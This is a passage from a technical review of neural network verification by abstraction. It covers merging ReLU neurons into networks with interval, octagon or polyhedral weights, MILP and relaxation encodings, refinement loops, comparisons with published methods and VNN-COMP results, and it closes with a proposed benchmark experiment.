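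To verify a whole network, we give each source its own vector z and sum the contributions to each target. The four constraints for a ReLU neuron then apply with L and U both equal to this sum. The result is a mixed integer linear program with one 0/1 variable per neuron, as for an interval network. If an input can be negative, we split it into its positive part p and negative part n as before, and use separate vectors z⁺ and z⁻ with Az⁺ ≤ bp and Az⁻ ≤ bn. The input's contribution is then z⁺ − z⁻.

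Verifying these networks is therefore NP-complete, so in theory it is no harder than verifying ordinary ones, but the programs are larger. An octagon on a column of k weights has up to 2k² constraints, so a layer with eight sources and eight targets has up to 1,024.

If some constraints connect different columns, we can drop them and keep the rest. This is sound because it only enlarges the weight set, and the resulting bound is never looser than the one from intervals. In the octagon network that Sotoudeh and Thakur define directly, the two weights in the first layer share a source and the two in the second share a target. Keeping the first layer's constraints and replacing the second layer's octagon with a box gives a maximum output of 6.75 at input 1. The exact maximum is 5.5, and intervals in both layers give 9.75.

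### Using the original columns

For a merged network, at least when only the sources are merged, the scaled original columns already describe the smallest polyhedron. Using them directly is more compact than computing inequalities.

Let a group of n sources have the merged value x. An allowed column is a weighted average of the n scaled columns. We give each original source j a variable vj, equal to its share in that average multiplied by nx. The variables must then satisfy

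vj ≥ 0, and the vj in each group add up to n · x.

The sums that reach the targets are Mv, where M is the original weight matrix. The bounds are at least as tight as an octagon's, because every octagon that covers the merged weights contains this polyhedron.

The three-output example becomes

v1 + v2 = 2h, y1 = v1 + v2, y2 = v1, y3 = v2,

and y1 = y2 + y3 follows immediately.

We derived this group-sum encoding from Sotoudeh and Thakur's soundness proof, and it is also untested. With the shares from that proof, every vj equals the value of the original neuron j, so the encoding's solutions always include the original network's run.

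The encoding therefore reintroduces one continuous variable for every neuron that merging removed. But the program is hard mainly because of its 0/1 variables, and there is still only one of those per merged neuron. An ACAS Xu network merged into eight neurons per layer would have 48 of them, plus 300 continuous variables for the original hidden neurons.

If interval arithmetic on the original network shows that neuron j never exceeds some number, we can also cap vj at that number. For inputs from −1 to 1, both hidden neurons in the three-output example are at most 1, so v1 and v2 are too. This lowers the upper bound on y2 from 2 to 1, which is exact. The bound on y1 stays at 2, because v1 and v2 can still be 1 at the same time.

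### Merging the targets too

Between two hidden layers, both the sources and the targets are usually merged. A merged target can then receive any weighted average of its group's original sums. A formula for this average would again contain products of unknowns, because it multiplies the unknown row shares by the unknown values v.

We can avoid them by bounding the merged target's sum from both sides. For each original source, take the smallest and the largest weight from that source into the target group. These numbers form a lower row l and an upper row u, and the merged sum s must satisfy

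l · v ≤ s ≤ u · v.

The example matrix with rows (1, −2, 3), (4, −5, 6) and (7, −8, 9) shows how this works. As before, we merge the first two sources into one with value x1, leave the third source alone with value x2, and merge the first and third targets. The constraints are

v1 + v2 = 2x1, v3 = x2

v1 − 8v2 + 3v3 ≤ s1 ≤ 7v1 − 2v2 + 9v3

s2 = 4v1 − 5v2 + 6v3

At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, subtracting s2 from the limits on s1 shows that s1 − s2 lies between −3(v1 + v2) = −6 and 3(v1 + v2) = 6. Intervals allow a difference of 24. The octagon also limits the difference to 6, but it needs a constraint to do so, while here the limit follows from the shared variables v1 and v2.

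The method is sound. Let v be the original neurons' values. They are non-negative, so every original sum in the target group lies between l · v and u · v. The soundness proof requires only that the merged neuron receive some number between the smallest and largest of these sums, and every such number satisfies the constraints. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

The method is also never looser than the interval network. If we replace every entry of u in a source group with the group's largest entry, u · v cannot decrease, because v is non-negative. The entries of v in that group add up to nx, so the group then contributes nx times its largest weight. This is the upper limit from Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal. The same argument with the smallest entry gives the lower limit.

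We can write the ReLU constraints as they do, with l · v for L and u · v for U. Each merged neuron needs the same four constraints and one 0/1 variable, and each source group needs one extra equation. We again have to split inputs that can be negative, and swap l and u for the negative part. Biases again count as weights from an unmerged neuron with the value 1.

We derived this extension too, and nobody has measured how much it helps on a trained network. The entries of u are often smaller than the interval network's upper ends, so u · v may change sign where U didn't. Some neurons would then need a 0/1 variable that they didn't need before, which may slow the method down.

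Relations between weights that share a target are lost. In the earlier example y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), with inputs between 0 and 1, u is (1, 1), so y can reach 4, the same as with intervals, while the octagon gives 2. We can restore the bound of 2 by capping the merged sum s at 1, since neither original sum ever exceeds 1. In general, we can cap s at the largest upper bound of any original sum in its group, but this constant won't always recover as much as an octagon would.

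An exact encoding can replace the relaxation. The exact limits on s are the smallest and largest original sums in the group, and 0/1 variables can select which row attains each limit. A group of six targets needs up to 12 of these variables, plus one for ReLU, while the six unmerged neurons needed at most six. The exact encoding only makes sense for a few neurons where the extra precision matters.

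### Relaxing the products

For an arbitrary octagon or polyhedron we can keep the weights as variables and relax each product. McCormick's relaxation is the standard choice. If w lies between l and u and x lies between a and b, then z = wx satisfies

z ≥ l · x + a · w − l · a, z ≥ u · x + b · w − u · b

z ≤ u · x + a · w − u · a, z ≤ l · x + b · w − l · b

We used the third earlier to bound the product of a weight and a neuron's value, and the others follow in the same way. Together they are the tightest linear constraints on z that we can derive from the ranges of w and x alone.

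In the triangle example from the hardness proof, three inputs range over [0, 1], three weights range over [−1, 1], and no two weights may have a positive sum. The third and fourth inequalities become z ≤ x and z ≤ w + 1 − x, so each product is at most (w + 1)/2. Adding them gives

y ≤ (w1 + w2 + w3 + 3)/2 ≤ 1.5,

since the three weights can't add up to more than 0. The true maximum is 1. The relaxation reaches 1.5 with w = 0, x = ½ and z = ½ for every input, although the real products would be 0.

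The gap can be much larger. If every pair among ten weights satisfies the same condition, the true maximum is still 1, but the relaxation gives 5 and intervals give 10.

Spatial branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the ranges of the variables and relaxing each part again. In the triangle, splitting w1 at 0 is enough. If w1 is at least 0, the other two weights can't be positive, so y ≤ w1 ≤ 1. If w1 is at most 0, its product can't be positive, and the other two products add up to at most 1 because w2 + w3 ≤ 0.

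Multiplying the constraints themselves by the inputs also works. From w1 + w2 ≤ 0 and w1 + w3 ≤ 0 we get w1x1 ≤ −w2x1 and w1x1 ≤ −w3x1. Multiplying w2 + w3 ≤ 0 by 1 − x1 gives w2 + w3 ≤ w2x1 + w3x1. Combining the three shows that

2w1x1 ≤ −(w2 + w3).

Doing this for all three inputs and adding the results gives y ≤ −(w1 + w2 + w3). If we double the first bound, y ≤ (w1 + w2 + w3 + 3)/2, and add it to this one, the weights cancel and leave 3y ≤ 3.

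| Method for the triangle | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| Independent intervals | 3 |
| McCormick relaxation | 1.5 |
| McCormick, after splitting x1 at ½ | 1.25 |
| McCormick, after splitting w1 at 0 | 1 |
| McCormick, with multiplied constraints | 1 |

The same multiplication made the column encoding exact. In that encoding, all the weights in a constraint share a source, so multiplying by its value only produces products that we need anyway. Here it also produces products such as w2x1, which don't occur in the network. For a layer with eight sources and eight targets, we would have to relax 512 products, while the network uses only 64.

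Solvers for non-convex problems, such as SCIP and recent versions of Gurobi, already combine McCormick relaxations with branching, so we could give them an octagon network directly, with 0/1 variables for the ReLU neurons and bilinear constraints for the layers. This is probably the quickest way to get a working verifier for every weight set, including those that don't come from merging.

Its guarantees are weaker than those for a mixed integer linear program. The error from relaxing the product of w and x is at most a quarter of the width of w's range times the width of x's range. This error shrinks as the solver splits the ranges, so in principle the solver can prove every property that holds with some margin. But splitting can go on forever in a borderline case, and solvers stop at a tolerance. This is hard to avoid when the exact solution may be an irrational number.

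Running time is the greater worry. A ReLU neuron has two cases, so one split settles it, while a product may need many splits before its error is small enough. We need to split only a layer's neuron values, which are far fewer than its weights, because a product becomes linear once we know x. As the table shows, though, splitting an input can be less effective than splitting a weight. I expect this approach to work for networks with perhaps tens of related weights and to work poorly with the hundreds in a merged ACAS Xu network, but no experiments have tested this.

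### Weight sets with generators

Another way to describe related weights is to start from a central matrix and add multiples of fixed matrices, called generators:

W = C + β1G1 + … + βqGq, with each β between −1 and 1.

This is a matrix zonotope, which control theorists use for systems whose matrices are uncertain. The weights in the three-output example's second layer form one with a single generator, because the columns (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2) are the ends of the segment

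(2, 1, 1) + β · (0, 1, −1).

To push a set of neuron values through the layer, we write the values as a zonotope as well and multiply out. If h ranges from 0 to 1, then h = ½ + ½α with α between −1 and 1, and the output is

(1, ½, ½) + α · (1, ½, ½) + β · (0, ½, −½) + αβ · (0, ½, −½).

The product αβ also lies between −1 and 1, so we replace it with a new independent variable γ and get an ordinary zonotope. Every vector in the sum satisfies y1 = y2 + y3, so the zonotope keeps this relation. But y2 is now ½ + ½α + ½β + ½γ, which ranges from −1 to 2 instead of the correct 0 to 2, because γ can now be −1 when α and β are both −1.

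The method needs no optimisation, so one layer takes little time. It scales poorly with depth, because a layer with p generators for its input values and q for its weights has p + q + pq for its output. With 8 generators for the first layer's input and 64 for each layer's weights, there are 584 after one layer and 38,024 after two, even if ReLU adds none. A practical tool would have to replace the generators with fewer after each layer, which loses precision again.

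Zonotopes also have the wrong shape for many merged weights. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, but the smallest polyhedron containing the columns (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) is a triangle. Suppose a zonotope contains these columns and the weights at each of its points sum to 3. By symmetry, it also contains the reflection of (3, 0, 0) in its centre c. The first weight of this reflection is 2c1 − 3, which is negative unless c1 is at least 1.5. The same argument applies to c2 and c3, but the three coordinates can't all be at least 1.5 because they sum to 3. So any zonotope containing these columns must include points with a negative weight or points whose weights don't sum to 3.

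We could describe any bounded polyhedron by adding linear constraints on the multipliers β. The shares in the group-sum encoding are multipliers constrained in this way. For merged sources, that encoding seems better than a zonotope because it needs no new variables for the products.

### Adding related weights to DeepPoly

All the methods so far except zonotopes need an optimisation solver. DeepPoly, introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), works without one and handles much larger networks. It substitutes each neuron's linear bounds backward, layer by layer, until the bounds depend only on the inputs.

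In one example, the separate ranges of the two outputs prove only that the first output minus the second is at least −1. Substitution proves that this difference is at least 1, so the first output is always larger.

ReLU has two natural lower bounds, 0 and its argument s. Keeping both would double the number of lower bounds with every neuron that enters a sum, so DeepPoly keeps the one that gives the smaller area between the lower and upper lines.

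Singh and colleagues tested whether classifiers of handwritten digits keep their label when every pixel can change by up to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a network with 1,810 hidden neurons, DeepPoly proved this for 69% of images, and DeepZ, an earlier verifier that uses zonotopes, proved it for 46%. On a network with 4,106 hidden neurons, DeepPoly proved it for 79% and DeepZ for 58%. But DeepPoly isn't always the better choice. On a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden neurons, trained to be easy to verify, both proved 97% of the cases for changes of up to 0.1, but DeepPoly took 400 seconds on average and DeepZ took 133.

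DeepPoly already allows coefficients to be uncertain in a limited way. Singh and colleagues use small intervals for the coefficients so that the proofs stay valid despite rounding errors. If an interval contains only non-negative or only non-positive numbers, the substitution continues. If it contains both positive and negative numbers, the tool uses the neuron's smallest and largest values instead. Rounding rarely produces such an interval, but merging weights often does, and the analysis would then be little better than interval arithmetic. SymPoly, the extension for bit-flip attacks, handles such weights better but treats each one independently.

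A rule for related weights would have to choose a whole column at once. Suppose that during substitution we need an upper bound on c1s1 + … + cmsm, where s1, …, sm are the sums that reach the targets. A source with value x and column w contributes (c1w1 + … + cmwm) · x. Since x isn't negative, we can find the largest value of c1w1 + … + cmwm over all allowed columns and use it as the new coefficient of x. The coefficients are then ordinary numbers again, so the substitution can continue to the previous layer.

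For y2 + y3 − y1 in the three-output example, both columns give 0 + 2 − 2 = 0, so the new coefficient of h is 0 and the bound is exact. With independent intervals, the coefficient would be 2.

We can find the best column for a merged source without a solver by trying each original column in the group, picking the best row for each merged target, and multiplying the result by the group size. With 48 sources and eight merged targets, one substitution step takes 384 multiplications. This rule covers the same relations as the group-sum encoding. We derived both in the same way, and neither has been tested. The rule should be easy to add to DeepPoly or SymPoly, and it could also supply the constants M for an exact solver.

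This method doesn't handle weights that share a target. The weights that maximize the sum depend on the neuron values, so the largest possible sum is a convex function of those values, not a linear one. A linear upper bound has to lie above this function everywhere in the region. We could check the bound at every corner of the box that contains the source neurons' values, but with eight sources the box has 256 corners, and each requires solving a linear program over the weights.

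### Octagons for neuron values

Tools that already use octagons seem like natural candidates for verifying octagon networks. Bak and colleagues represent neuron values by octatopes, which are octagons transformed by a linear map and a shift. A layer with fixed weights changes only this transformation, so it turns an octatope into another octatope with the same underlying octagon. To maximise a linear function over an octatope, they convert the task into a minimum-cost flow problem, which in theory is easier than general linear programming.

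They used octatopes to speed up an exact analysis of ACAS Xu. That analysis splits the set of values at each ReLU neuron whose sum can have either sign, and normally solves linear programs to find out which neurons these are. A quick check with an octatope can show that a sum never changes sign, which makes the linear program unnecessary. Octatopes did this better than zonotopes, but each split cuts off part of the set, and fitting a new octagon around what remains takes linear programs of its own. Adding up both kinds gives these totals for three of their seven cases:

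| Property and network | No quick check | Zonotopes, not refitted | Zonotopes, refitted | Octatopes, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 3, network 1–6 | 91,762 | 11,152 | 16,147 | 117,771 |
| Property 3, network 5–2 | 54,758 | 15,523 | 29,011 | 197,954 |
| Property 4, network 2–7 | 38,748 | 3,851 | 6,782 | 50,721 |

In all seven cases, octatopes needed more linear programs in total than the analysis without any quick check. The flow algorithm was also slower in practice than Gurobi, taking about 1.9 milliseconds per problem compared with 0.17. It failed on 0.65% of the problems, while Gurobi always returned a result. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that refitting and the flow software must improve before octatopes save time overall.

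Uncertain weights would take away the main advantage, because the image of an octatope under a varying map is generally not an octatope and can have curved sides. We would therefore need an additional approximation at every layer. The flow algorithm could still be useful for an octagon network that doesn't come from merging, because finding the best column for DeepPoly's substitution means maximising a linear function over an octagon. For merged networks, trying the original columns is simpler and more precise.

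### Tropical polyhedra

Tropical polyhedra use an arithmetic that replaces addition with taking the maximum, and multiplication with addition. ReLU is linear in this arithmetic, so *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (Goubault, Palumby and colleagues, 2021) can apply it without losing precision. Ordinary linear layers are not linear in this arithmetic, so the method has to approximate them.

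One of their examples has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a neuron y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1). The goal is to show that y1 is at most 0.5 when x1 is between −0.25 and 0.25. A single convex set covering the possible pairs (x1, y1) for the whole input range can't prove this, because it must also include points above the bend of the ReLU. The tropical polyhedron follows the bend and proves the property.

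For the linear layers, Goubault and colleagues start from a box around the source values and compute the tightest limits on single outputs and on differences between outputs. Their octagon version adds limits on sums. When the weights are fixed, a direct formula gives these limits. For example, to bound y1 − y2 from above, we subtract each source's weight into y2 from its weight into y1 and multiply the result by whichever end of the source's range gives the larger product. We then add up the products and add the bias of y1 minus the bias of y2.

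Octagon weights fit this formula well because it uses only the difference between two weights with the same source, and an octagon contains the largest value of that difference. If no source is negative, we can put the octagon's limit into the formula in place of the fixed difference. If there are also no constraints between different columns, the result is the tightest possible bound over the box. For the scaled columns (6, 4) and (10, 8) and a source between 0 and 1, the bounds on y1 − y2 are 0 and 2, while intervals give −2 and 6. Limits on sums of outputs work the same way. Goubault and colleagues don't consider uncertain weights, so this rule is also our own and untested.

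The rest of their method is less promising for merged networks. A tropical polyhedron can be described by its corner points or by its inequalities, and combining several layers requires converting between the two. On a network with 105 neurons and one hidden layer, their prototype took 0.75 seconds with corner points alone and 815 seconds with both descriptions. A network with five hidden layers and only 59 neurons took 1,682 seconds with both. This is partly due to slow software with exact arithmetic, but the conversion can also take exponential time. The simpler version is also imprecise because it only tracks differences. On one small network, it gave an upper bound of 6 for an output whose true maximum was 2. However, the formulas for linear layers don't depend on tropical arithmetic, so a verifier could use them to quickly compute octagon bounds on each layer's sums and leave the ReLU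 neurons to a mixed integer solver.

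## Does abstracting first pay, and must the result be an abstract network?

Abstracting first is worthwhile if the whole procedure takes less time than verifying the original network directly. Besides verifying the small network, we have to choose the groups, compute the weight sets, test each counterexample on the original network, and refine the abstraction when the counterexample is spurious. If the abstraction never becomes precise enough, we have to verify the original network anyway.

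Suppose direct verification takes time D per query, and the abstract network takes time S and settles the query with probability p. Building it takes time A, which we can spread over k queries. If we fall back on the original network whenever the abstraction fails, the average time is A/k + S + (1 − p) · D, which is less than D exactly when

A/k + S < p · D.

An abstract network that takes a tenth of the time to solve therefore increases the total time if it settles fewer than one query in ten. In the 2019 experiment by Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, building the network took much less time than solving it, so S and p matter most, and both depend on which neurons we merge.

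### Choosing the groups

There are about 560 trillion ways to divide 50 neurons into two groups, so we need a rule for picking one. For an interval network, the neurons in a group should have similar incoming weights and similar outgoing weights, because merging takes the hull of each.

Suppose a source with value 1 feeds two neurons through weights 1 and 2, and these feed one target through weights 3 and 1. The target receives 3 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 5. After the two neurons are merged, the incoming weight lies in [1, 2] and the outgoing weight in 2 · [1, 3] = [2, 6], so the target can receive anything from 2 to 12.

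We can do better by rescaling the neurons first. Since ReLU(2s) = 2 · ReLU(s), halving the second neuron's incoming weight and doubling its outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged. Both incoming weights are then 1 and the outgoing weights are 3 and 2, so the target receives between 4 and 6. We derived this step from the merging formula and have not tested it on trained networks.

Elboher and colleagues choose which neurons to merge by incoming weights alone, which suits their different way of merging. For each pair of neurons, they find the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights, then merge the pair for which it is smallest. In their example, three neurons have the incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The largest difference is 3 for the first and second neurons, 2 for the second and third, and 1 for the first and third, so they merge the first and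 third. Comparing all pairs took negligible time relative to the verification.

They also need to decide when to stop merging. They can pick some sample inputs and stop as soon as the abstract network violates the property on one of them, or they can merge as much as possible and rely on refinement to restore the lost precision.

### The refinement loop

Elboher and colleagues use counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique in program verification. The loop has four steps:

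1. Verify the abstract network. If it is safe, the original is safe too, and the loop ends.
2. If the verifier finds a violation, run the original network on the same input. If the original's output is also unsafe, the property is false, and the loop ends.
3. If the original's output is safe, choose a merged group and split one or more neurons off from it.
4. Recompute the weights around the new groups and return to the first step.

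The loop always ends if the verifier does, because every split adds a neuron and eventually nothing remains merged.

Elboher and colleagues choose which neuron to split off by comparing the original and abstract networks on the spurious input. For each edge into an original neuron, they multiply the change in the edge's weight by the change in the neuron's value. The neuron with the largest product leaves its group. In their example, merging all three neurons gives the incoming weights (4, −1). On the input (1, 0), the original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. Each neuron's largest product is 3 · 3 = 9 for the first, 0 for the second and 2 · 2 = 4 for the third, so the first neuron leaves.

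For interval networks, the soundness proof suggests another untested rule. It shows that a merged neuron can always take the mean of its group's values, so we could split the group whose merged value is furthest from that mean.

Splitting a group takes little computation. In a network with 50 neurons per layer, splitting a group of 25 means rechecking 25 · 100 = 2,500 original weights. Octagons take more work, but rebuilding the two neighbouring weight sets is still quick for matrices of the size considered earlier. Most of the computation goes into solving the network, which now has one more neuron and one more 0/1 variable.

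The solver can reuse some of its earlier work after a split, because splitting a neuron never widens the exact output range of an interval network. If the two parts contain a and b neurons and take the values u and v, the unsplit neuron can take the value (au + bv)/(a + b) and supply the same total to the next layer. Any bound we proved before the split therefore remains valid.

Many rounds can still make the loop slow. If each split adds 10% to the solving time, all the rounds together take at most 11 times as long as the last one. If the solving time barely changes, 300 rounds take about 300 times as long as one. Splitting several groups at once reduces the number of rounds, but may add neurons that the proof doesn't need.

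### Merging into an ordinary network

The abstract network doesn't need sets of weights if we only want to bound one output from one side. Elboher and colleagues construct a smaller, ordinary network whose output is always at least as large as the original's. If the smaller network's output never exceeds c, neither does the original's.

They first sort the hidden neurons by whether their outgoing weights are positive or negative, and by whether raising the neuron's value raises or lowers the final output. Working backward from the output, they split each neuron with mixed effects into copies that have the same incoming weights but keep only the outgoing edges that fit their class. This takes at most four copies per neuron and doesn't change what the network computes.

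Only neurons in the same class can be merged. Each outgoing weight of the merged neuron is the sum of the corresponding old weights. Each incoming weight is the largest of the corresponding old weights if the neuron raises the output, and the smallest if it lowers the output. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) builds on the same rule.

In the earlier example, both neurons raise the output. The merged neuron has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 + 1 = 4, so the target receives 8. The correct value is 5, and the interval network allows up to 12.

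This comparison has the same result whenever both methods merge the same groups of sorted neurons. Each of the ordinary network's weights then lies in the corresponding interval, so the ordinary network is one instantiation of the interval network, and its output can't exceed the interval network's exact maximum. Because the neurons are sorted, we know in advance which instantiation gives a safe upper bound, so the verifier doesn't have to search over weights.

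Like the interval encoding, the rule needs source values that are never negative. Elboher and colleagues mention this when they explain an example, but they state their lemma for every input. One of their small networks is a counterexample to the lemma. An input x feeds two neurons through the weights 1 and −1, and the neurons' outgoing weights are 1 and 2. Merging the neurons gives 3 · ReLU(x). At x = −1, the merged network returns 0, less than the original's 2.

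As with interval networks, we can solve the problem by splitting each input into its positive and negative parts or by leaving the first hidden layer unmerged. Elboher and colleagues' code may already handle it.

### What ordinary weights cannot do

Sorting can lose relations that an interval network preserves. Suppose h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1, and

g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2), g2 = ReLU(h1 + h2), y = g1 − g2.

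The output is always 0. If we merge h1 and h2 into one neuron h with interval weights, then g1 and g2 both equal 2h, so y is still 0. But sorting first splits h1 and h2 into separate copies for g1 and g2, because raising them raises the output through g1 and lowers it through g2. The merged copy for g1 takes the largest incoming weights and becomes x1 + x2, while the one for g2 takes the smallest and becomes 0. The output bound is then 2(x1 + x2), which can reach 4.

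An ordinary network of this kind also answers only one question. Bounding five outputs from above and below takes ten networks, while one interval network provides all ten bounds. For a property that involves several outputs, Elboher and colleagues add neurons that turn it into a condition on one output. For example, y2 exceeds y1 or y3 exactly when

ReLU(y2 − y1) + ReLU(y2 − y3) > 0.

They consider the overhead of the extra neurons negligible. In *DeepAbstract*, Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) object that the method grows exponentially with the number of outputs. That would be true if we sorted the neurons by their effect on each output separately, since m outputs allow 2^m combinations of effects. Combining the outputs first avoids this growth.

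### Results with sorted neurons

Elboher and colleagues tested their method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with Marabou, a complete verifier for ReLU networks. Each network has 300 hidden neurons. Sorting can increase these to 1,200, and merging as much as possible then reduces them to at most 24. Starting from these smallest networks was almost always faster than using sample inputs to stop merging early, even though it required more refinement.

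They ran two sets of queries with a limit of 20 hours each:

| Queries | Answered with abstraction | Answered by Marabou alone | Median time with abstraction | Median time for Marabou alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on two safety properties | 58 | 35 | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
| 900 on robustness | 805 | 893 | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |

The medians cover only the queries that both versions answered, and the times include only Marabou's running time. On the robustness queries, abstraction was usually far faster but failed on 88 more queries than the version without it, so abstraction would work best with the original network as a fallback.

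The abstract networks that settled the safety queries had 385 neurons on average, more than the original 310. Reaching that size from 24 hidden neurons takes about 350 splits. The method was still about 60 times as fast, so the number of neurons alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Elboher and colleagues suggest that keeping many of the original neurons merged helped. For the robustness queries, the final networks had only 104 neurons on average.

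### Merging neurons that behave alike

Two neurons with quite different weights can produce similar values on the inputs that matter. Ashok and colleagues therefore run the network on a set of sample inputs and list each neuron's values. They group neurons with similar lists using k-means clustering, which divides them into a given number of groups, aiming for little variation within each. They keep one neuron from each group, leave its incoming weights unchanged, and replace its outgoing weights with the sum of the group's outgoing weights.

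For each layer, from first to last, Ashok and colleagues search for the smallest number of groups that keeps the network's accuracy above a threshold. On classifiers of handwritten digits with six hidden layers, this merging removed 5.7% of the neurons at 50 neurons per layer, 30% at 200 and 62% at 1,000. Accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. Wide networks therefore seem to benefit more from merging than would ACAS Xu, which they left out partly because they considered it too compact.

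One can deploy the small network in place of the original. A proof about it then applies directly, so no over-approximation is necessary. For the largest classifier, DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the original but took less than 21 minutes on the small network.

If we want to keep the original network, we have to account for the differences between merged neurons. Ashok and colleagues do this by widening DeepPoly's bounds by each neuron's distance from the neuron that represents it. They tried this on 200 images with a network of six layers of 300 neurons. The last column of the table adds the time to recheck the unproved images on the original network, if every image takes equally long:

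| Neurons removed | Images proved | Time | Time with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 197 | 48 min | 48 min |
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 min | 37 min |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 min | 68 min |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 min | 82 min |

Removing slightly more neurons turned a saving into a loss. In the last row, DeepPoly still proved 196 images robust on the reduced network, but none of these proofs transferred to the original network because the widened bounds were too loose.

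The transfer as printed also has a gap, because it measures the distances only on the sample inputs. Suppose the only sample is x = 0, and the network computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Both hidden neurons are 0 on the sample, so their distance is 0. Merging them gives the outgoing weight 1 − 1 = 0, and the transferred bounds fix y at 0 for every input, but the original network returns 1 at x = 1. The proofs in the table are therefore reliable only if the distances also hold throughout the region around each image.

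### Moving the error into the biases

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, close this gap by using bounds that hold for the whole input region. They remove neurons whose values stay within a small tolerance of a common number and add everything those neurons could have contributed to the next layer's biases.

For example, suppose two neurons always output values between 0.98 and 1, and their weights into a target are 2 and −1. Together they contribute between 2 · 0.98 − 1 = 0.96 and 2 · 1 − 0.98 = 1.02. We can delete both neurons and add [0.96, 1.02] to the target's bias, while all remaining weights stay exact.

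An interval bias is much easier to handle than an interval weight because it is added and never multiplies a neuron's value. A verifier can treat it as one more input, so most existing verifiers can accept the reduced network. The loss of precision depends on how much the removed neurons vary over the input region, rather than on how much the weights in a group differ, as it does with interval weights.

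The method works through the network layer by layer. Interval arithmetic bounds the next layer in advance, so the verifier never has to propagate a more complicated set through the neurons it is about to remove. Ladner and Althoff start with a very small network and try again with more neurons if the proof fails, until in the worst case they are back to the original network.

On networks with two, four or six layers of 256 neurons, they kept only 5% to 15% of the neurons and still verified all the images of handwritten digits they tested. The following results are for networks with six layers of 200 neurons, when each pixel can change by 0.005. The proof rates are relative to what the same verifier could prove on the original network:

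| Tolerance | Sigmoid: neurons left | Sigmoid: proved | ReLU: neurons left | ReLU: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 51% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The tolerance hardly affects the size of the ReLU network, because most of the neurons that abstraction removes are 0 throughout the region and can be removed without changing the network's output there. But a mixed integer solver with good bounds wouldn't branch on these inactive neurons anyway, so removing them helps it less than it helps a verifier that carries a large set through every layer.

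Images allow another reduction, since neighbouring pixels often have similar values. For one convolutional network, Ladner and Althoff compressed the 784 inputs to 28 on average, which reduced the total time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. The gain on ACAS Xu was smaller. For one property, keeping 61% of the neurons reduced the time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. Ladner and Althoff built the reduced network once and reused it while splitting the input region, which is sound because the reduced network's bounds hold on every part of that region.

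Ladner and Althoff also compare their results with INNAbstract, a method by Boudardara and colleagues that uses interval weights. They report that it can reduce an ACAS Xu network to 10 neurons in total, but that the output sets then have a radius of up to 10^17, which is too large to prove the properties.

In later work on checkable proofs, Elboher and colleagues also merge neurons with similar bounds. A merge changes only the neurons' layer and the next one, so a proof checker can verify each merge separately.

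### Current verifiers as the baseline

The 2019 case for interval networks relied on a comparison with Gurobi, which did not return a result for the full ACAS Xu network. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams that competed on 25 sets of benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 30 sets of benchmarks, with networks of up to 138 million parameters.

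α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. For smaller networks, it also uses a mixed integer program with tight bounds on the intermediate neurons, instead of the single large constant M in the 2019 encoding.

None of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions merging neurons, including that of CORA, which came sixth and whose team includes both Ladner and Althoff. The descriptions are short, so a tool may do more than its developers list, but they clearly don't consider merging one of their most important techniques. NNV came fifth, and its latest version can analyse some changes to weights, so interval weights are not entirely new to current tools.

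ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks, with 186 queries on the 45 networks. The time limits total six hours, an average of just under two minutes per query, whereas Elboher and colleagues allowed 20 hours per query. We can't tell from the limits how many queries the tools answered, but Ladner and Althoff's time of 7.38 seconds on a full network shows that direct verification can be fast even on an ordinary laptop processor.

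### For which networks the case still holds

For networks the size of ACAS Xu, the 2019 argument no longer holds, because Marabou alone could answer nearly all the robustness queries on the full networks. Abstraction helped Marabou with the harder safety properties, but that comparison is also several years old and used ordinary weights.

The case for reducing a network first is stronger when the network is wide and the input region is small. Many neurons then barely vary or are always 0, and we can remove them with little or no loss. But this favors exact weights with interval biases, because interval weights would add unnecessary uncertainty.

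Abstract networks may have an advantage when the input region is large or there are many different queries. Ladner and Althoff's reduction depends on the region, and Elboher and colleagues' depends on the output they want to bound. An interval, octagon or polyhedral network covers every input and every output, provided the verifier handles negative inputs correctly. We could therefore spend hours looking for a good grouping and reuse the resulting network for thousands of queries. This helps only if the network is precise enough for us to settle a reasonable share of them, and the evidence for interval weights is not encouraging so far.

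### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would compare five methods on the same computer, with the same time limit:

- a current verifier on the original network
- the same verifier after removing neurons with nearly constant values
- the same verifier after sorting and merging neurons into an ordinary network
- an interval network, with the repair for negative inputs and a separate, tight constant for each neuron
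- the group-sum encoding or an octagon network, with the same groups as the interval network

The networks should include ACAS Xu, for comparison with earlier work, and fully connected classifiers with 100 to 1,000 neurons per layer, because the savings seem to grow with width. The queries for each network should cover both small regions around single inputs and much larger regions. The rule for choosing groups should be tuned on other networks and fixed before the test, since tuning it on the test queries would make abstraction look better than it is.

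The times must include choosing the groups, building the network, every round of refinement and any fallback to the original. For the smaller networks, we should also compute exact output ranges, to separate the precision lost by merging from the precision lost when a solver stops early or uses loose bounds.

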